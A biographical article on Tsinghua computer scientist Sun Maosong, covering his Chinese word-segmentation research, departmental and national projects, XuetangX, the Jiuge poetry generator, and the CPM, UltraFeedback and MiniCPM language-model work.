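# Sun Maosong: Tsinghua computer scientist and longtime head of the THUNLP laboratory

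## Education and early research on Chinese word segmentation, to 2006

Sun Maosong (孙茂松) is a professor of computer science at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the longtime head of its language laboratory, THUNLP. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse, translate and produce human language, and has focused mainly on Chinese.

His early research was on word segmentation, the task of dividing a Chinese sentence into words. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and a word may have one character or several. Most language software of the 1980s and 1990s worked on words: it looked them up, counted them and gave each a part of speech. A Chinese program therefore had to find the words first, and any mistake at that stage caused errors in the later ones. A search program that divides a sentence in the wrong place will match it to the wrong queries.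 A speech synthesiser has to distinguish 单 as a surname, pronounced *shàn*, from the ordinary word for "single", pronounced *dān*. Today's large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language) mostly do without a separate segmentation step, but they did not exist in the 1990s.

### Degrees, posts and Huang Changning

Sun took his bachelor's and master's degrees at Tsinghua. X-MOL, a Chinese site of researcher profiles, and LabIndex's *Maosong Sun (孙茂松)* both give 1988 for the master's, but X-MOL gives 1981 for the bachelor's and LabIndex gives 1986. The later date looks more plausible. A five-year course begun in 1981 would have ended in 1986, so X-MOL may have listed the year he enrolled, though this is a guess.

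Sun became a lecturer at Tsinghua in 1990, an associate professor in 1995 and a full professor in 2002, according to *Maosong Sun*, his profile at Academia Europaea, a pan-European academy that later elected him a foreign member. He received his doctorate in computational linguistics from City University of Hong Kong only in 2004. He had ties to City University by 1995, when a paper listed his address as both Tsinghua and City University. His co-author on the paper, Benjamin Tsou (also spelled T'sou), worked there.

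The senior figure at Tsinghua was Huang Changning. The university's NLP group dates to the 1970s and Huang was its first leader, according to *Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tsinghua University*, a page of institutional history from WantWords, a dictionary project of Sun's laboratory. LabIndex calls Sun a student of Huang's. Papers from the time are firmer evidence that the two worked together. Huang co-wrote two with Sun in 1997, and Sun thanked him for discussions in a third in 1998.

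### Overlapping ambiguity

The string 研究生命 illustrates the difficulty. The simplest segmentation method is maximal matching, in which a program scans the sentence and always takes the longest dictionary word that matches. Scanning from left to right gives 研究生 ("graduate student") and 命 ("fate"), while scanning from right to left gives 生命 ("life") and then 研究 ("research"). This is called an overlapping ambiguity because 生 can form a word with the characters on either side.

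The category is older than Sun's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *A Segmentation Matrix Method for Chinese Segmentation Ambiguity Analysis*, credit the basic classification to a 1984 work by Liang as well as to Sun. What Sun does claim, in a first-person statement on GESDA's *Maosong Sun* (2025), a page run by a Geneva science foundation, is to have proposed two refinements: maximal overlapping ambiguities, and the division into true and pseudo ambiguities. (He also mentions leading the project for an ISO standard on word segmentation.)

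A maximal overlapping ambiguity is the whole stretch of text over which dictionary words keep overlapping. In 充分发挥 ("bring fully into play"), the dictionary words 充分 ("fully"), 分发 ("distribute") and 发挥 ("bring into play") each overlap the next, and it makes sense to resolve all four characters together rather than each overlap separately.

The same string is a pseudo ambiguity, because a dictionary allows the cut 充 | 分发 | 挥 but a writer of ordinary Chinese never means it. 研究生命 is a true ambiguity, because both readings occur in sensible sentences. 他研究生命的起源 means "he studies the origin of life", and 这个研究生命不好 means "this graduate student has bad luck". The distinction is useful because a program can store the right cut for each pseudo ambiguity and look it up, so only the true ones have to be decided from context.

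In *Ambiguity Resolution in Chinese Word Segmentation* (1995), Sun and T'sou examined how much trouble overlap causes in running text by applying maximal matching in both directions to 3,680 sentences. The two directions agreed and were right in 90.3% of them. In 340 sentences (9.24%), they disagreed and one of them was right. Both were wrong in only 17 sentences, and in 15 of those they gave the same wrong answer. Comparing the two outputs is therefore an easy way to find nearly all the problem sentences, but it misses those in which both directions make the same error. Chen and colleagues give the example 结合成分子时 ("when … combine into molecules"), which both directions segment as 结合 | 成分 | 子时 ("combine, ingredient, midnight").

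### CSeg&Tag1.0

In *CSeg&Tag1.0* (1997), Sun, Shen and Huang described a complete system that segments unrestricted text and labels each word with its part of speech in the same operation. They thought the field had spent too long on new algorithms and lacked knowledge of which facts about Chinese a program needs and how to combine them.

The system's dictionary held 60,133 words with their frequencies and parts of speech. A corpus (a large collection of text from which a program learns statistics) of about 400,000 hand-tagged words supplied the probabilities of one part of speech following another, and a second, untagged corpus of 20 million characters supplied statistics on characters. The system also had lists of 200,000 Chinese personal names, 38,769 foreign names in Chinese transcription and 17,637 Chinese place names. Names are a problem for segmentation because no dictionary can contain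 them all and Chinese has no capital letters to mark them. The team estimated that ignoring unknown words reduced precision by about 10%, compared with about 3% for ambiguities among ordinary words.

The program worked in three stages:

- Three modules, one for each type of name, looked for candidates. Each ran maximal matching first and then searched mainly the runs of single characters left over, since an unknown name usually falls to pieces there. Surnames, titles and typical name characters helped to fix the boundaries.
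- A fourth module settled conflicts between the candidates. In a sample of 497 sentences, 17.7% contained more than one candidate, and these nearly always clashed. The module resolved about 77% of the clashes.
- A final module considered every remaining combination of words and tags and picked the most probable sequence. The number of combinations can be enormous. One example sentence had 76 possible segmentations, and a single one of the 76 allowed 1,296 sequences of tags.

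Sun and colleagues reported that the program segmented 98.0% to 99.3% of words correctly and tagged 91.0% to 97.1% correctly, at about 100 characters a second on a Pentium 133. It found 95.0% to 99.0% of the unknown words in the texts, and 87.6% to 95.3% of the unknown words it proposed were real. The researchers called the tests preliminary and did not give the size of the test texts, so the ranges are hard to interpret. They aimed for about 99% accuracy in segmentation and 95% in tagging on any text, and wrote that much work remained.

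### Segmentation without a dictionary

In *Chinese Word Segmentation without Using Lexicon and Hand-crafted Training Data* (1998), Sun, Shen and Tsou examined how well a machine could segment Chinese using only raw text, with no dictionary, hand-marked examples or rules about Chinese words. Richard Sproat and Chilin Shih had earlier tried this by joining pairs of characters that occur together unusually often, but their method could produce only two-character words.

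The new algorithm decides, for each position between two neighbouring characters, whether to bind them or cut. It uses two statistics. The first is mutual information:

mi(x:y) = log₂ [ p(x,y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x,y) is the probability that x is directly followed by y, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of each character on its own. If x and y appeared together only by chance, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. A high value means the two characters belong together.

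To illustrate the calculation for 研究生命 with invented counts, suppose a corpus of one million characters contains 研, 究 and 命 1,000 times each and 生 4,000 times.

| Position | Occurrences of the pair (invented) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 研:究 | 512 | 9 |
| 究:生 | 64 | 4 |
| 生:命 | 512 | 7 |

The link between the middle two characters is the weakest, which is correct if the text is about research on life. But a program that joined every pair with mutual information above 2.5, the threshold Sproat and Shih used, would join all three pairs and output one four-character "word". Mutual information is reliable when it is very high or very low, but much less so in between.

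The second statistic therefore compares each character's two neighbours. For a character y between x and z, the t-score is:

ts(y) = [ p(z|y) − p(y|x) ] / √[ var(p(z|y)) + var(p(y|x)) ]

The term p(z|y) is the probability that z comes next after y, p(y|x) is the probability that y comes next after x, and the denominator allows for the uncertainty of both estimates. A positive score means that y is bound more closely to the character on its right, and a negative score to the one on its left. This score belongs to a character, whereas the program needs a number for the position between two characters. Sun and Tsou had solved that in 1995 by subtracting one score from the next:

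dts(x:y) = ts(x) − ts(y)

If x leans right and y leans left, the difference is positive and the two should stay together. If they lean away from each other, the difference is negative and the program should tend to cut between them.

With the invented counts, 生 follows 究 in 6.4% of cases and 究 follows 研 in 51.2%, so 究 is tied much more strongly to 研 on its left than to 生 on its right. Taking the variance of a proportion p from n cases as p(1−p)/n, its t-score is −25.5. The character 命 follows 生 in 12.8% of cases, so 生 is tied more strongly to 命 on its right than to 究 on its left, with a t-score of 6.8. The difference between the two scores is −25.5 − 6.8 = −32.3, which strongly favors a cut between 究 and 生, giving 研究 | 生命.

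The value −32.3 depends only on these four characters, so it is the same in the sentence about the unlucky graduate student, where the cut is wrong. Such local statistics can handle a pseudo ambiguity well, but resolving a true ambiguity requires looking at more of the sentence.

The full algorithm goes through each sentence twice. It first sorts every position into one of four bands for each statistic, using that statistic's mean and standard deviation within the sentence. The program binds the characters on either side of a position if mutual information there is in the top band, and cuts between them if it is in the bottom band. Most of the middle cases depend on whether the difference of t-scores forms a local peak or trough relative to the neighbouring positions. A peak favours binding even if its value is low, and a trough favours cutting even if its value is high. The weaker the other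 evidence, the more pronounced the peak or trough has to be. A further rule allows a position to be given the same decision as its neighbour, which helps with three-character words. On the second pass, the program decides the remaining positions using the 2.5 threshold.

Sun and colleagues collected their statistics from about 20 million characters of news and tested the program on 100 random sentences from outside that corpus. It marked 1,456 of 1,587 positions correctly, or 91.75%. This figure is not comparable with the 98% reported for CSeg&Tag1.0, which is a percentage of whole words. A word is correct only if both its edges and every position inside it are marked correctly, so the share of correct words must have been lower than 91.75% suggests. The paper also reports no test of Sproat and Shih's method on the same sentences, so it does not show how much the second statistic added.

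The main aim, though, was to improve existing segmenters, especially on unknown words and unfamiliar subjects, and there is better evidence that the two statistics help in that role. In 1995 Sun and T'sou had used them to choose between forward and backward matching in the 340 sentences where the two disagreed. They chose correctly in 85.9%, against 50% for always trusting one direction. Sun, Huang and Tsou raised the rate for overlapping ambiguities to 90.3% in *Using Character Bigram for Ambiguity Resolution in Chinese Word Segmentation* (1997). As late as 2023, the linguist Chu-Ren Huang wrote in *Practical and Robust Chinese Word Segmentation and PoS Tagging* that the best methods still relied heavily on training data and did not suit new topics or genres.

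The 1998 paper appeared at the joint Montreal meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society in NLP. THUNLP, Sun's laboratory, describes him as the earliest scholar at a mainland Chinese institution to publish at ACL. Zhou Ming, who left Tsinghua for Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, told Synced in *Microsoft Research Asia* (2019) that when Microsoft founded the laboratory, the only ACL article from China was by Huang Changning's team. He may well have meant this paper, but he gave no title, and Huang appears in it only in the acknowledgements.

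### Covering ambiguity and the years to 2006

The other basic kind of ambiguity, besides overlap, is covering ambiguity, in which a string can be either one word or a sequence of shorter words. For example, 中将 can mean "lieutenant general", or it can be 中, ending a phrase that means "in …", followed by 将, "will". *Covering Ambiguity Resolution in Chinese Word Segmentation Based on Contextual Information* (2002), by Luo, Sun and Tsou, treats each of 90 common cases like a word with two senses. Their program compared the three words on either side with the typical neighbours of each reading in 77,654 hand-sorted training sentences.

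Luo and colleagues used CSeg&Tag1.0 as a baseline. On the 26 strings whose two readings were most evenly balanced, it was right 68.48% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the more common reading (67.92%). The new method was right 93.58% of the time on the same strings. On the strings where one reading was most dominant, always choosing the more common reading beat the new method, so they kept that rule there and reached 96.58% accuracy over all 90 strings. The parts of speech of adjacent words, which the 1997 system relied on, evidently carry too little information to resolve this kind of ambiguity.

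By the mid-2000s Sun was also working on text categorisation, the automatic sorting of documents by subject. At the 2006 ACL meeting, he, Li Jingyang and Zhang Xian presented a study of whether this task needed segmentation at all. It compared words with pairs of adjacent characters, which a program can extract without segmenting the text. Sun returned to learning from unsegmented text in a 2009 paper that used punctuation as a ready-made marker of word boundaries.

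## Department leadership, the founding of THUNLP and national projects, 2007 to 2017

Sun headed Tsinghua's computer science department from 2007 to 2010. The head (系主任) of a Chinese university department oversees its teaching, research and staff. In *英才勃发 智行无疆* (2010), the department's set of answers for school-leavers choosing a university, Sun said it had more than 120 staff, including over 30 full professors and five members of national academies, among them the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. He added that the department had come first in the 2006 national assessment with full marks.

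From 2011 Sun was the department's Communist Party secretary (党委书记), and Wu Jianping, an internet engineer, was its head. The secretary leads the department's Party committee, which is responsible for political education, Party membership and much of student life. The secretary and head make the main decisions together in a joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders. When the department began to reform its employment system in November 2014, Sun chaired the meeting and Wu explained the plan, according to the department's alumni newsletter, *系友通讯* (2015). In one month, Sun reviewed the work of the student counsellors and heard the results of a survey of all the department's thousand or so postgraduates, according to a round-up of department news, *我系吴建平教授当选电气电子工程师学会院士(IEEE Fellow)* (2011).

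He was still secretary on 28 June 2016, when he signed a donation agreement for the department, as reported in the second *系友通讯* of 2016. Liu Yiqun held the post by late August 2020. The department's *首届计算机与金融双学士学位新生见面会举行* (2020) refers to Sun as a former head and former secretary. He may have stepped down around 2018, when he took a senior post at the university's new Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but that is a guess.

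Sun was also editor-in-chief of the alumni newsletter, which is the fullest source for several of the projects described below, including his own.

### THUNLP

Sun founded THUNLP in 2008, according to his Academia Europaea biography, but WantWords uses the same short name for the group that Huang Changning led in the 1970s. Most likely, Sun gave an existing group a new name and a wider programme. The full name, Natural Language Processing and Computational Humanities and Social Sciences Laboratory, reflects the aim of joining language technology to the study of literature, history and society. His biography describes it as the first laboratory in China to stress interdisciplinary research of such breadth, but that claim is too vague to verify.

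The permanent staff was small. THUNLP's *People* (2013), a list that the laboratory kept updating until about 2018, has four working members of staff:

- Sun himself
- Liu Yang, an associate professor who worked on machine translation
- Liu Zhiyuan, an assistant researcher who had taken his doctorate in the laboratory in 2011, with a thesis on extracting keywords
- Luan Huanbo, also an assistant researcher

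There were also two retired professors, 15 doctoral students and 11 master's students, though some of the students had probably left by the last update. Graduates went to employers including Google, Baidu, Microsoft and Yahoo.

The thesis titles on the same page show how students' topics changed. Around 2000, several students wrote on word segmentation. Ten years later, students were studying blog post tags, people's Chinese typing habits and the design of a Uyghur search engine. Hardly any of the theses are about the humanities or society as such. That half of the programme is easier to find in Sun's joint projects and, later, in the poetry system Jiuge. Tsinghua formed a digital humanities team in 2015, and UKCHA's *清华大学数字人文* lists Sun among its core members, with Liu Shi, the dean of humanities.

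By 2016 the laboratory had moved to neural networks. That year Sun co-authored two of the department's nine papers at AAAI and four of its 11 at IJCAI, both leading conferences in artificial intelligence. One of the AAAI papers, by Xie Ruobing, Liu Zhiyuan, Sun and others, dealt with knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (Beijing, capital of, China). Programs usually learn a list of numbers for each entity from the triples it appears in, so they cannot represent an entity that appears in none. The new model also learned from written descriptions of the entities, so it could produce the numbers for a new entity from its description alone.

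### Punctuation and "natural annotation"

Li Zhongguo was a doctoral student in the laboratory from 2006 to 2011. In 2009 he and Sun published *Punctuation as Implicit Annotations for Chinese Word Segmentation* in the journal *Computational Linguistics*. In a 2018 profile on its news page, *最新动态*, the laboratory describes Sun as the first scholar at a mainland institution to publish in that journal.

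A Chinese word never runs across a comma or a full stop, so the character before the mark must end a word and the character after it must begin one. Dividing text into words by hand is slow and expensive, but punctuation already marks a huge number of correct word boundaries in any large collection of ordinary text.

The string 研究生命 from the earlier work shows how this could help. Suppose that in a large collection many clauses end with 研究 ("research") and many others begin with 生命 ("life"). A program can learn from the first group that 究 often ends a word when it follows 研, and from the second that 生 often begins a word when 命 comes next. Both patterns support the cut 研究 | 生命 in the middle of a sentence, where no punctuation marks the boundary. But some clauses also end with 研究生 ("graduate student"), so the program still has to weigh the evidence for each reading.

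Punctuation provides many examples of word boundaries but none of positions inside a word, so a program trained only on punctuation could learn to cut everywhere. Li and Sun also used a hand-segmented corpus, so their method still required manual work. Its main advantage was in recognising unknown words, which it did considerably better than earlier methods. CSeg&Tag1.0 had relied on long lists of names for these words. It makes sense that punctuation helps, because a new name will appear next to a comma somewhere long before anyone adds it to a dictionary.

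Sun saw punctuation as one case of what he called natural annotation, the marks that people leave in text for their own reasons and that a machine can treat as if a linguist had made them. He explains the idea in a statement on GESDA's page. (The page is dated 2025, but he evidently wrote the statement around 2010, since he calls the 2009 paper recent.) Some marks are explicit, such as punctuation, link text, search queries, Wikipedia entries and blog tags. Others are implicit in the way people habitually use the language. A blog tag is a reader's or writer's judgement of what a post is about, which is what a keyword program has to learn.

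Each kind of mark is useful for only a few tasks. Sun asked whether a program that combined them all could reach some degree of deep understanding of language. He left the question open and described the punctuation result as preliminary. Large language models later learned a great deal from unlabelled text by predicting words, without anyone having to collect and combine the different kinds of marks.

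In June 2014 Sun gave a talk on language processing and big data at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies. He named deep learning, knowledge graphs and the extraction of facts from unrestricted text as the important frontiers. He thought the central problem was still how to analyse the structure of any sentence. Automatic analysis of Chinese grammar and meaning was barely adequate at the time, in his view, but large amounts of data combined with existing tools might make the task possible.

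Sun also applied his experience with Chinese to other languages that need word segmentation. This work led to ISO 24614-1, an international standard that sets out the basic concepts and general principles of word segmentation. Sun describes himself as its only project leader. The standard was a final draft when he wrote his statement, and ISO published it in 2010.

### National and international projects

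From 2007, Sun led the overall expert group for a key project on Chinese-centred multilingual processing, according to X-MOL. The project was part of the 863 Program, China's former national programme for high-technology research. An expert group of this kind normally plans and supervises the work of several teams, so the post is better evidence of his standing in the field than of research in his own laboratory.

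Sun was chief scientist of a project on Chinese computing on the web, worth about US$4 million, under the 973 Program, China's national program for basic research. In his Academia Europaea biography he calls himself the only NLP scholar in China to have received this type of funding, a claim that depends partly on who counts as an NLP scholar.

The project closest to THUNLP's stated aim came from the National Social Science Fund. In 2013 the fund approved a major project on how Chinese memes spread through social media, with Sun as chief expert. A meme in this sense is any phrase or idea that people copy from one another. The department's *系友通讯* reported that this was the first major project its computer scientists had won from the fund, but gave no figure for the grant. The plan had five parts:

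- the sociological theory of how memes spread
- ways to recognise and classify them
- a linguistic study of them, with a database
- the mechanics of their spread through a network
- trial applications

Sun's partners included scholars from outside computer science, such as Kang Shiyong, a dean of literature at Ludong University, and Jin Jianbin of Tsinghua's journalism school.

Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore (NUS) set up a joint centre for search technology in 2010. Sun directed it with Chua Tat-Seng of NUS, though Academia Europaea dates his post from 2011. The centre worked on searching live media, processing several languages, analysing social networks and building the databases and distributed systems needed for this work. According to the first *系友通讯* of 2016, Singapore's National Research Foundation had put in S$10 million, or about US$7 million at the time.

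Sun's biography instead describes NExT++, a joint programme of the same two universities and the University of Southampton, with US$14.6 million from the same foundation. That is about twice as much, and the 2016 report does not mention Southampton. NExT++ was probably a later and larger phase of the centre. If so, the US$14.6 million may include the original grant.

The largest sum came from the search company Sogou, which gave Tsinghua 180 million yuan (nearly US$28 million) in April 2016 to set up the Tiangong Institute for Intelligent Computing. Sogou and the department had run a joint laboratory since 2007, and the company's chief executive, Wang Xiaochuan, had graduated from the department. Sun became deputy chair of the institute's management committee. The money was for the university's work on artificial intelligence in general, not for THUNLP alone.

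### XuetangX

Sun's best-known project of these years was XuetangX (学堂在线), Tsinghua's platform for massive open online courses (MOOCs). His Academia Europaea biography dates its development to 2012, while THUNLP gives 2013.

According to the fullest account, in the July 2014 issue of *系友通讯*, Sun and Zhou Lizhu, a former head of the department, began in the second half of 2012 to urge the university's leaders to take up online courses. In May 2013 the university set up a steering group under its president, opened a research centre for online education with Sun as director, and joined edX, the platform that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had founded.

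On 1 June 2013 edX released its software as open source. Tsinghua decided to build a Chinese platform on it and gave Sun's centre about a hundred days to do so. He assembled a team on 6 June, and XuetangX opened to the public 126 days later, on 10 October. The date 2012 can therefore refer only to the first proposals, because the edX code was not yet public that year.

The team could work this quickly because it started from existing software. It translated edX and wrote a video player that did not rely on YouTube, which is blocked in mainland China. It also added full-text search, automatic marking of students' computer programs and a system for testing the platform. Most of the developers were teachers and students from the department, with help from other parts of the university. The newsletter, which Sun edited, calls the result the first Chinese-language MOOC platform in the world, and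 Sun repeats the claim in his biography.

That December Sun spoke about MOOCs to university computing teachers. He thought MOOCs might reshape higher education, but he warned the teachers not to treat them as a cure for everything. He also told them not to ignore MOOCs or fear their effect on the traditional classroom.

Sun's team ran the platform only briefly. Tsinghua founded a company, MuHua, in December 2013 and had handed XuetangX over to it by the summer of 2014. The department remained responsible for research and for developing the next version. In April 2014, edX gave XuetangX the sole right to offer edX courses in mainland China.

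| Date | Registered users | Course enrolments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2014 | over 120,000 | nearly 200,000 |
| August 2020 | over 58.8 million | 183 million |

The 2020 figures are from Sun's biography, where he also ranks XuetangX among the world's three largest MOOC platforms. Nearly all of the growth came after the handover. Sun and his team deserve credit for building the platform quickly and early, but the company and the universities that supplied the courses contributed at least as much to its later size.

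The project also brought Sun posts in online education. Academia Europaea lists him as director of Tsinghua's online education research centre from 2014 and as deputy director of a similar centre under the Ministry of Education from 2015. The newsletter dates both appointments earlier, to May 2013 and April 2014, and is probably right, because it reported them within about a year and gave the circumstances of each. In 2018 he became deputy director of a national engineering laboratory for online learning.

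## Poetry generation, language models and preference data at THUNLP, 2015 to 2026

Jiuge (九歌), a program that writes classical Chinese poems, is the clearest result of THUNLP's plan to combine language technology with the humanities. Work on it probably began in 2015 or 2016. Yi Xiaoyuan, who joined as a master's student, led the project from 2016 to 2021, according to his project page, *Jiuge*. Slides from a lecture for AI 研习社, an online community for AI developers, list Sun as the supervisor, along with five graduate students. The team put a test version online in April 2017 and the full version that September.

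Jiuge's generator is a neural network, unlike CSeg&Tag1.0, which used a dictionary and name lists. It learned from a corpus of poems to predict each character based on the user's keywords, the earlier lines and the characters already generated in the current line.

In *Automatic Poetry Generation with Mutual Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yi, Sun and colleagues found two faults in this kind of training. The network overused stock phrases such as 不知 ("don't know") and 何处 ("where") because they are common in the corpus. It also learned one word at a time, whereas readers judge whole lines and poems. The team therefore trained it further to write poems that score well on four qualities. Sun was the second author and corresponding author.

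### How Jiuge learned to write better poems

A separate program scored each quality:

- **Fluency.** A language model calculates how probable each line is. The best score goes to a middling probability, since a very probable line is likely to be a cliché.
- **Coherence.** The score is the mutual information between each line and the lines before it.
- **Meaningfulness.** The score is high for words that are rare in the corpus as a whole, which counts against phrases like "don't know".
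- **Overall quality.** A classifier estimates whether the poem is a computer's work (1 point), an ordinary human poem (2) or a masterpiece (3). If it gives these a probability of 50%, 30% and 20%, the score is 1.7.

For a line S₂ that follows S₁, the formula for coherence is:

MI(S₁, S₂) = log P(S₂|S₁) − λ log P(S₂)

With λ = 1, this is the statistic Sun used in 1998 to decide whether two characters belong together, applied to lines of verse. Yi and colleagues set λ between 1 and 2, which penalises lines that would fit into any poem.

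The total reward was a weighted sum of scores for fluency (0.25), coherence (0.31), meaningfulness (0.14) and overall quality (0.30). In reinforcement learning, the generator writes poems, the program scores them, and training makes high-scoring poems more likely. Training on the reward alone was unstable, and the generator could start to ignore the user's keywords. The team therefore gave the reward 70% of the weight and kept the original word-by-word training for the other 30%.

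A single generator can also get stuck in a fairly good way of writing and never reach a better one. The team trained two generators together, from different starting points, and passed improvements between them. When both wrote a poem from the same keywords and one poem scored higher on all four qualities and by more than 10% in total, the generator with the weaker poem trained on the better one instead of its own. The program also compared the generators' average rewards over time. If one was ahead, an extra term in the training pulled the other's word probabilities towards the leader's.

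The average reward rose from 0.282 for the basic network to 0.321 with one generator and 0.369 with two. Human-written poems scored 0.649. A system trained on these rewards should score better on them, so the human ratings are more informative. Twelve experts on Chinese poetry rated 320 quatrains, 80 from each source, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three experts rated each poem.

| Source of the poems | Fluency | Coherence | Meaningfulness | Overall quality |
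|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 3.28 | 2.77 | 2.63 | 2.58 |
| Best earlier system | 3.23 | 2.88 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| Two generators | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Human poets | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.16 | 3.97 |

The improvement is large, about one point on every quality except fluency. Human poets were still significantly better on everything but fluency. The experts did not rate any poems from a generator trained alone, so only the automatic scores support the claim that learning in pairs helps.

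### Jiuge as a public system

Guo, Yi and colleagues described the public version in *Jiuge* (2019), again with Sun as corresponding author. They wanted the machine to assist poets rather than replace them, because they thought machines handled complex emotion and imagery poorly.

A user gives Jiuge keywords, a passage of text or a picture. Jiuge divides a passage into words with THULAC, the laboratory's segmenter, for which the team cites Li and Sun's 2009 paper on punctuation. Some modern words, such as "aeroplane", never occur in classical poetry, so Jiuge replaces them with related words that do, such as "fly". It then drafts the poem line by line, discarding candidates that break the rules of length, tone and rhyme and ranking the rest with three of the 2018 rewards. When the user changes a word, Jiuge can leave the rest unchanged, rewrite the remainder of the line or rewrite everything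 that follows.

The lecture slides, which seem to date from 2018, list one million visits to Jiuge since its launch. Yi's page now lists tens of millions of uses, from more than a hundred countries and regions. In August 2017 Jiuge competed against three living poets on Chinese state television. Yi writes that it passed a Turing test by the studio audience, though this is weaker evidence than the expert ratings.

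### CPM

In December 2020 a team of 25 people released CPM, a Chinese-language model of the same general type as OpenAI's GPT-3. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was English, and OpenAI had not published the model. The largest version of CPM had 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), compared with 175 billion for GPT-3. In *CPM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) wrote that they believed their model was the largest Chinese one of its kind at the time. They trained it for two weeks on 64 graphics processors, using 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, mostly encyclopaedias and web pages.

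Liu Zhiyuan, Huang Minlie and Han Wentao designed and led the research. The note on contributions lists Sun as an adviser, alongside Tang Jie, Li Juanzi and Zhu Xiaoyan. But the design used word segmentation, which Sun had worked on earlier. Previous Chinese models usually processed text one character at a time, which the team thought lost some of the meaning of words. They therefore segmented the corpus first and built a vocabulary of both words and characters from the result.

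CPM could pick up a task from a few examples. After "America, capital, Washington" and "China, capital, Beijing", it completed "Japan, capital" with "Tokyo". Its results without training for a particular task were uneven:

- It chose the right idiom out of ten to fill a blank in 68.5% of cases, and in 80.4% after training on the task.
- It picked the right topic for a news headline out of four in 70.3% of cases.
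- When it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, it was right in 44.2% of cases. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 37%.
- On one set of questions about a passage, its answer matched the correct one exactly in only 1.3% of cases, or 3.7% after one example. It tended to write long, repetitive answers.

The next model, *CPM-2* (2021), followed in June 2021 and put more emphasis on reducing cost.

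### UltraFeedback and preference data

A model trained only to imitate text may give fluent answers that are false or unhelpful. Developers therefore train it further on preference data, which are records of which answers to the same prompt are better. Collecting these judgments from people is slow and expensive, so open-source developers had few of them. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge instead. Sun was the last of 12 authors and one of five corresponding authors.

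The team took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. The pool included GPT-4, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and many open models. It had models of different sizes from the same family, so that a family's style would not be associated with good or bad quality. The team also gave each model a guiding principle before it answered, to make the answers more varied.

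GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had to follow written scoring standards and give reasons for its scores. In a separate step it wrote a critique of each answer. The finished dataset had about 256,000 answers and 340,000 comparisons between them.

Cui and colleagues used the data to train a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. On four sets of human judgements, it picked the answer that people preferred in 66.8% of cases on average, or 71.0% when also trained on other datasets. The best earlier open model with results on all four sets reached 60.1%.

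The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The team tried this with UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter model, on a test that compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. UltraLM won 76.5% of comparisons when it generated one answer and 91.5% when the reward model chose the best of 16. Reinforcement learning on the same rewards raised its average win rate across three tests from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%.

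GPT-4 both scored the training data and judged the results, so a model could raise these win rates just by learning GPT-4's preferences. To check this, the team asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with each student in about 60% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance. The students agreed with one another slightly less often, in 55% to 58% of cases.

This suggests that GPT-4 was about as reliable as a single student, but a second check is less reassuring. On 266 pairs, the students gave the team's models an average win rate of 64.3%, close to GPT-4's 67.3%. The averages are close partly because large differences cancel out:

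| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| Students (majority) | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

Judgments by Claude 3, a model from Anthropic, were further from the students' on average than GPT-4's were, so switching to another company's model did not solve the problem. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that model judges can favour an answer for its position, length or style. They had not deliberately included conversations about safety, and warned that a model trained on the data could still produce toxic text.

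Later researchers have often used a simpler version of the dataset. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains, the answer with the highest overall score is labelled "chosen", and a random one of the other three is labelled "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains a model on these pairs without a separate reward model. This is convenient, but it treats a small difference in score the same as a large one.

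*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a retest of the original pairs. Training a base model on them with DPO raised its average score over four tests from 0.506 to 0.542. The largest gain, from 0.083 to 0.155, was on AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as the judge. Scores for school mathematics and truthfulness rose by about 0.04 each, while the score for following precise instructions did not improve. A reward model trained on the pairs improved much more, from 0.290 to 0.577 on a test of judging answers.

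### MiniCPM

The laboratory soon used UltraFeedback to train its own models. *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) presented two models small enough for phones and personal computers, with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent the vocabulary. The larger one was about the size of CPM, but each was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, compared with about 60 billion for CPM.

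The main new idea concerned the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over the whole run, so they must choose the run's length in advance. Hu and colleagues kept it high for most of the run and lowered it quickly over roughly the last tenth. The model's errors fell sharply in that final phase. If more data became available, the team could resume training from the point just before the final phase.

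This also reduced the computation needed to test how much text a model of a given size should be trained on, because one long training run could replace many separate ones. Hu and colleagues estimated the best ratio at about 192 tokens per parameter on average, compared with about 20 in an influential 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. A higher ratio favours small models, which need less computation to run once trained.

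The team also saved its best data for the final phase. This raised the larger model's score on a test of Chinese knowledge from 40.0 to 52.6, and on school mathematics from 27.7 to 42.3, compared with a version that used ordinary text in that phase. After that phase, both versions had the same amount of further training on instructions.

MiniCPM-2.4B averaged 52.3 over a range of tests, against 49.0 for Mistral-7B and 41.5 for Llama2-13B, which were roughly three and five times as large. Llama2-13B did better on general knowledge in English, logical reasoning and common sense. Alibaba's Qwen-7B scored 59.7 in Chinese, against 51.1 for MiniCPM-2.4B.

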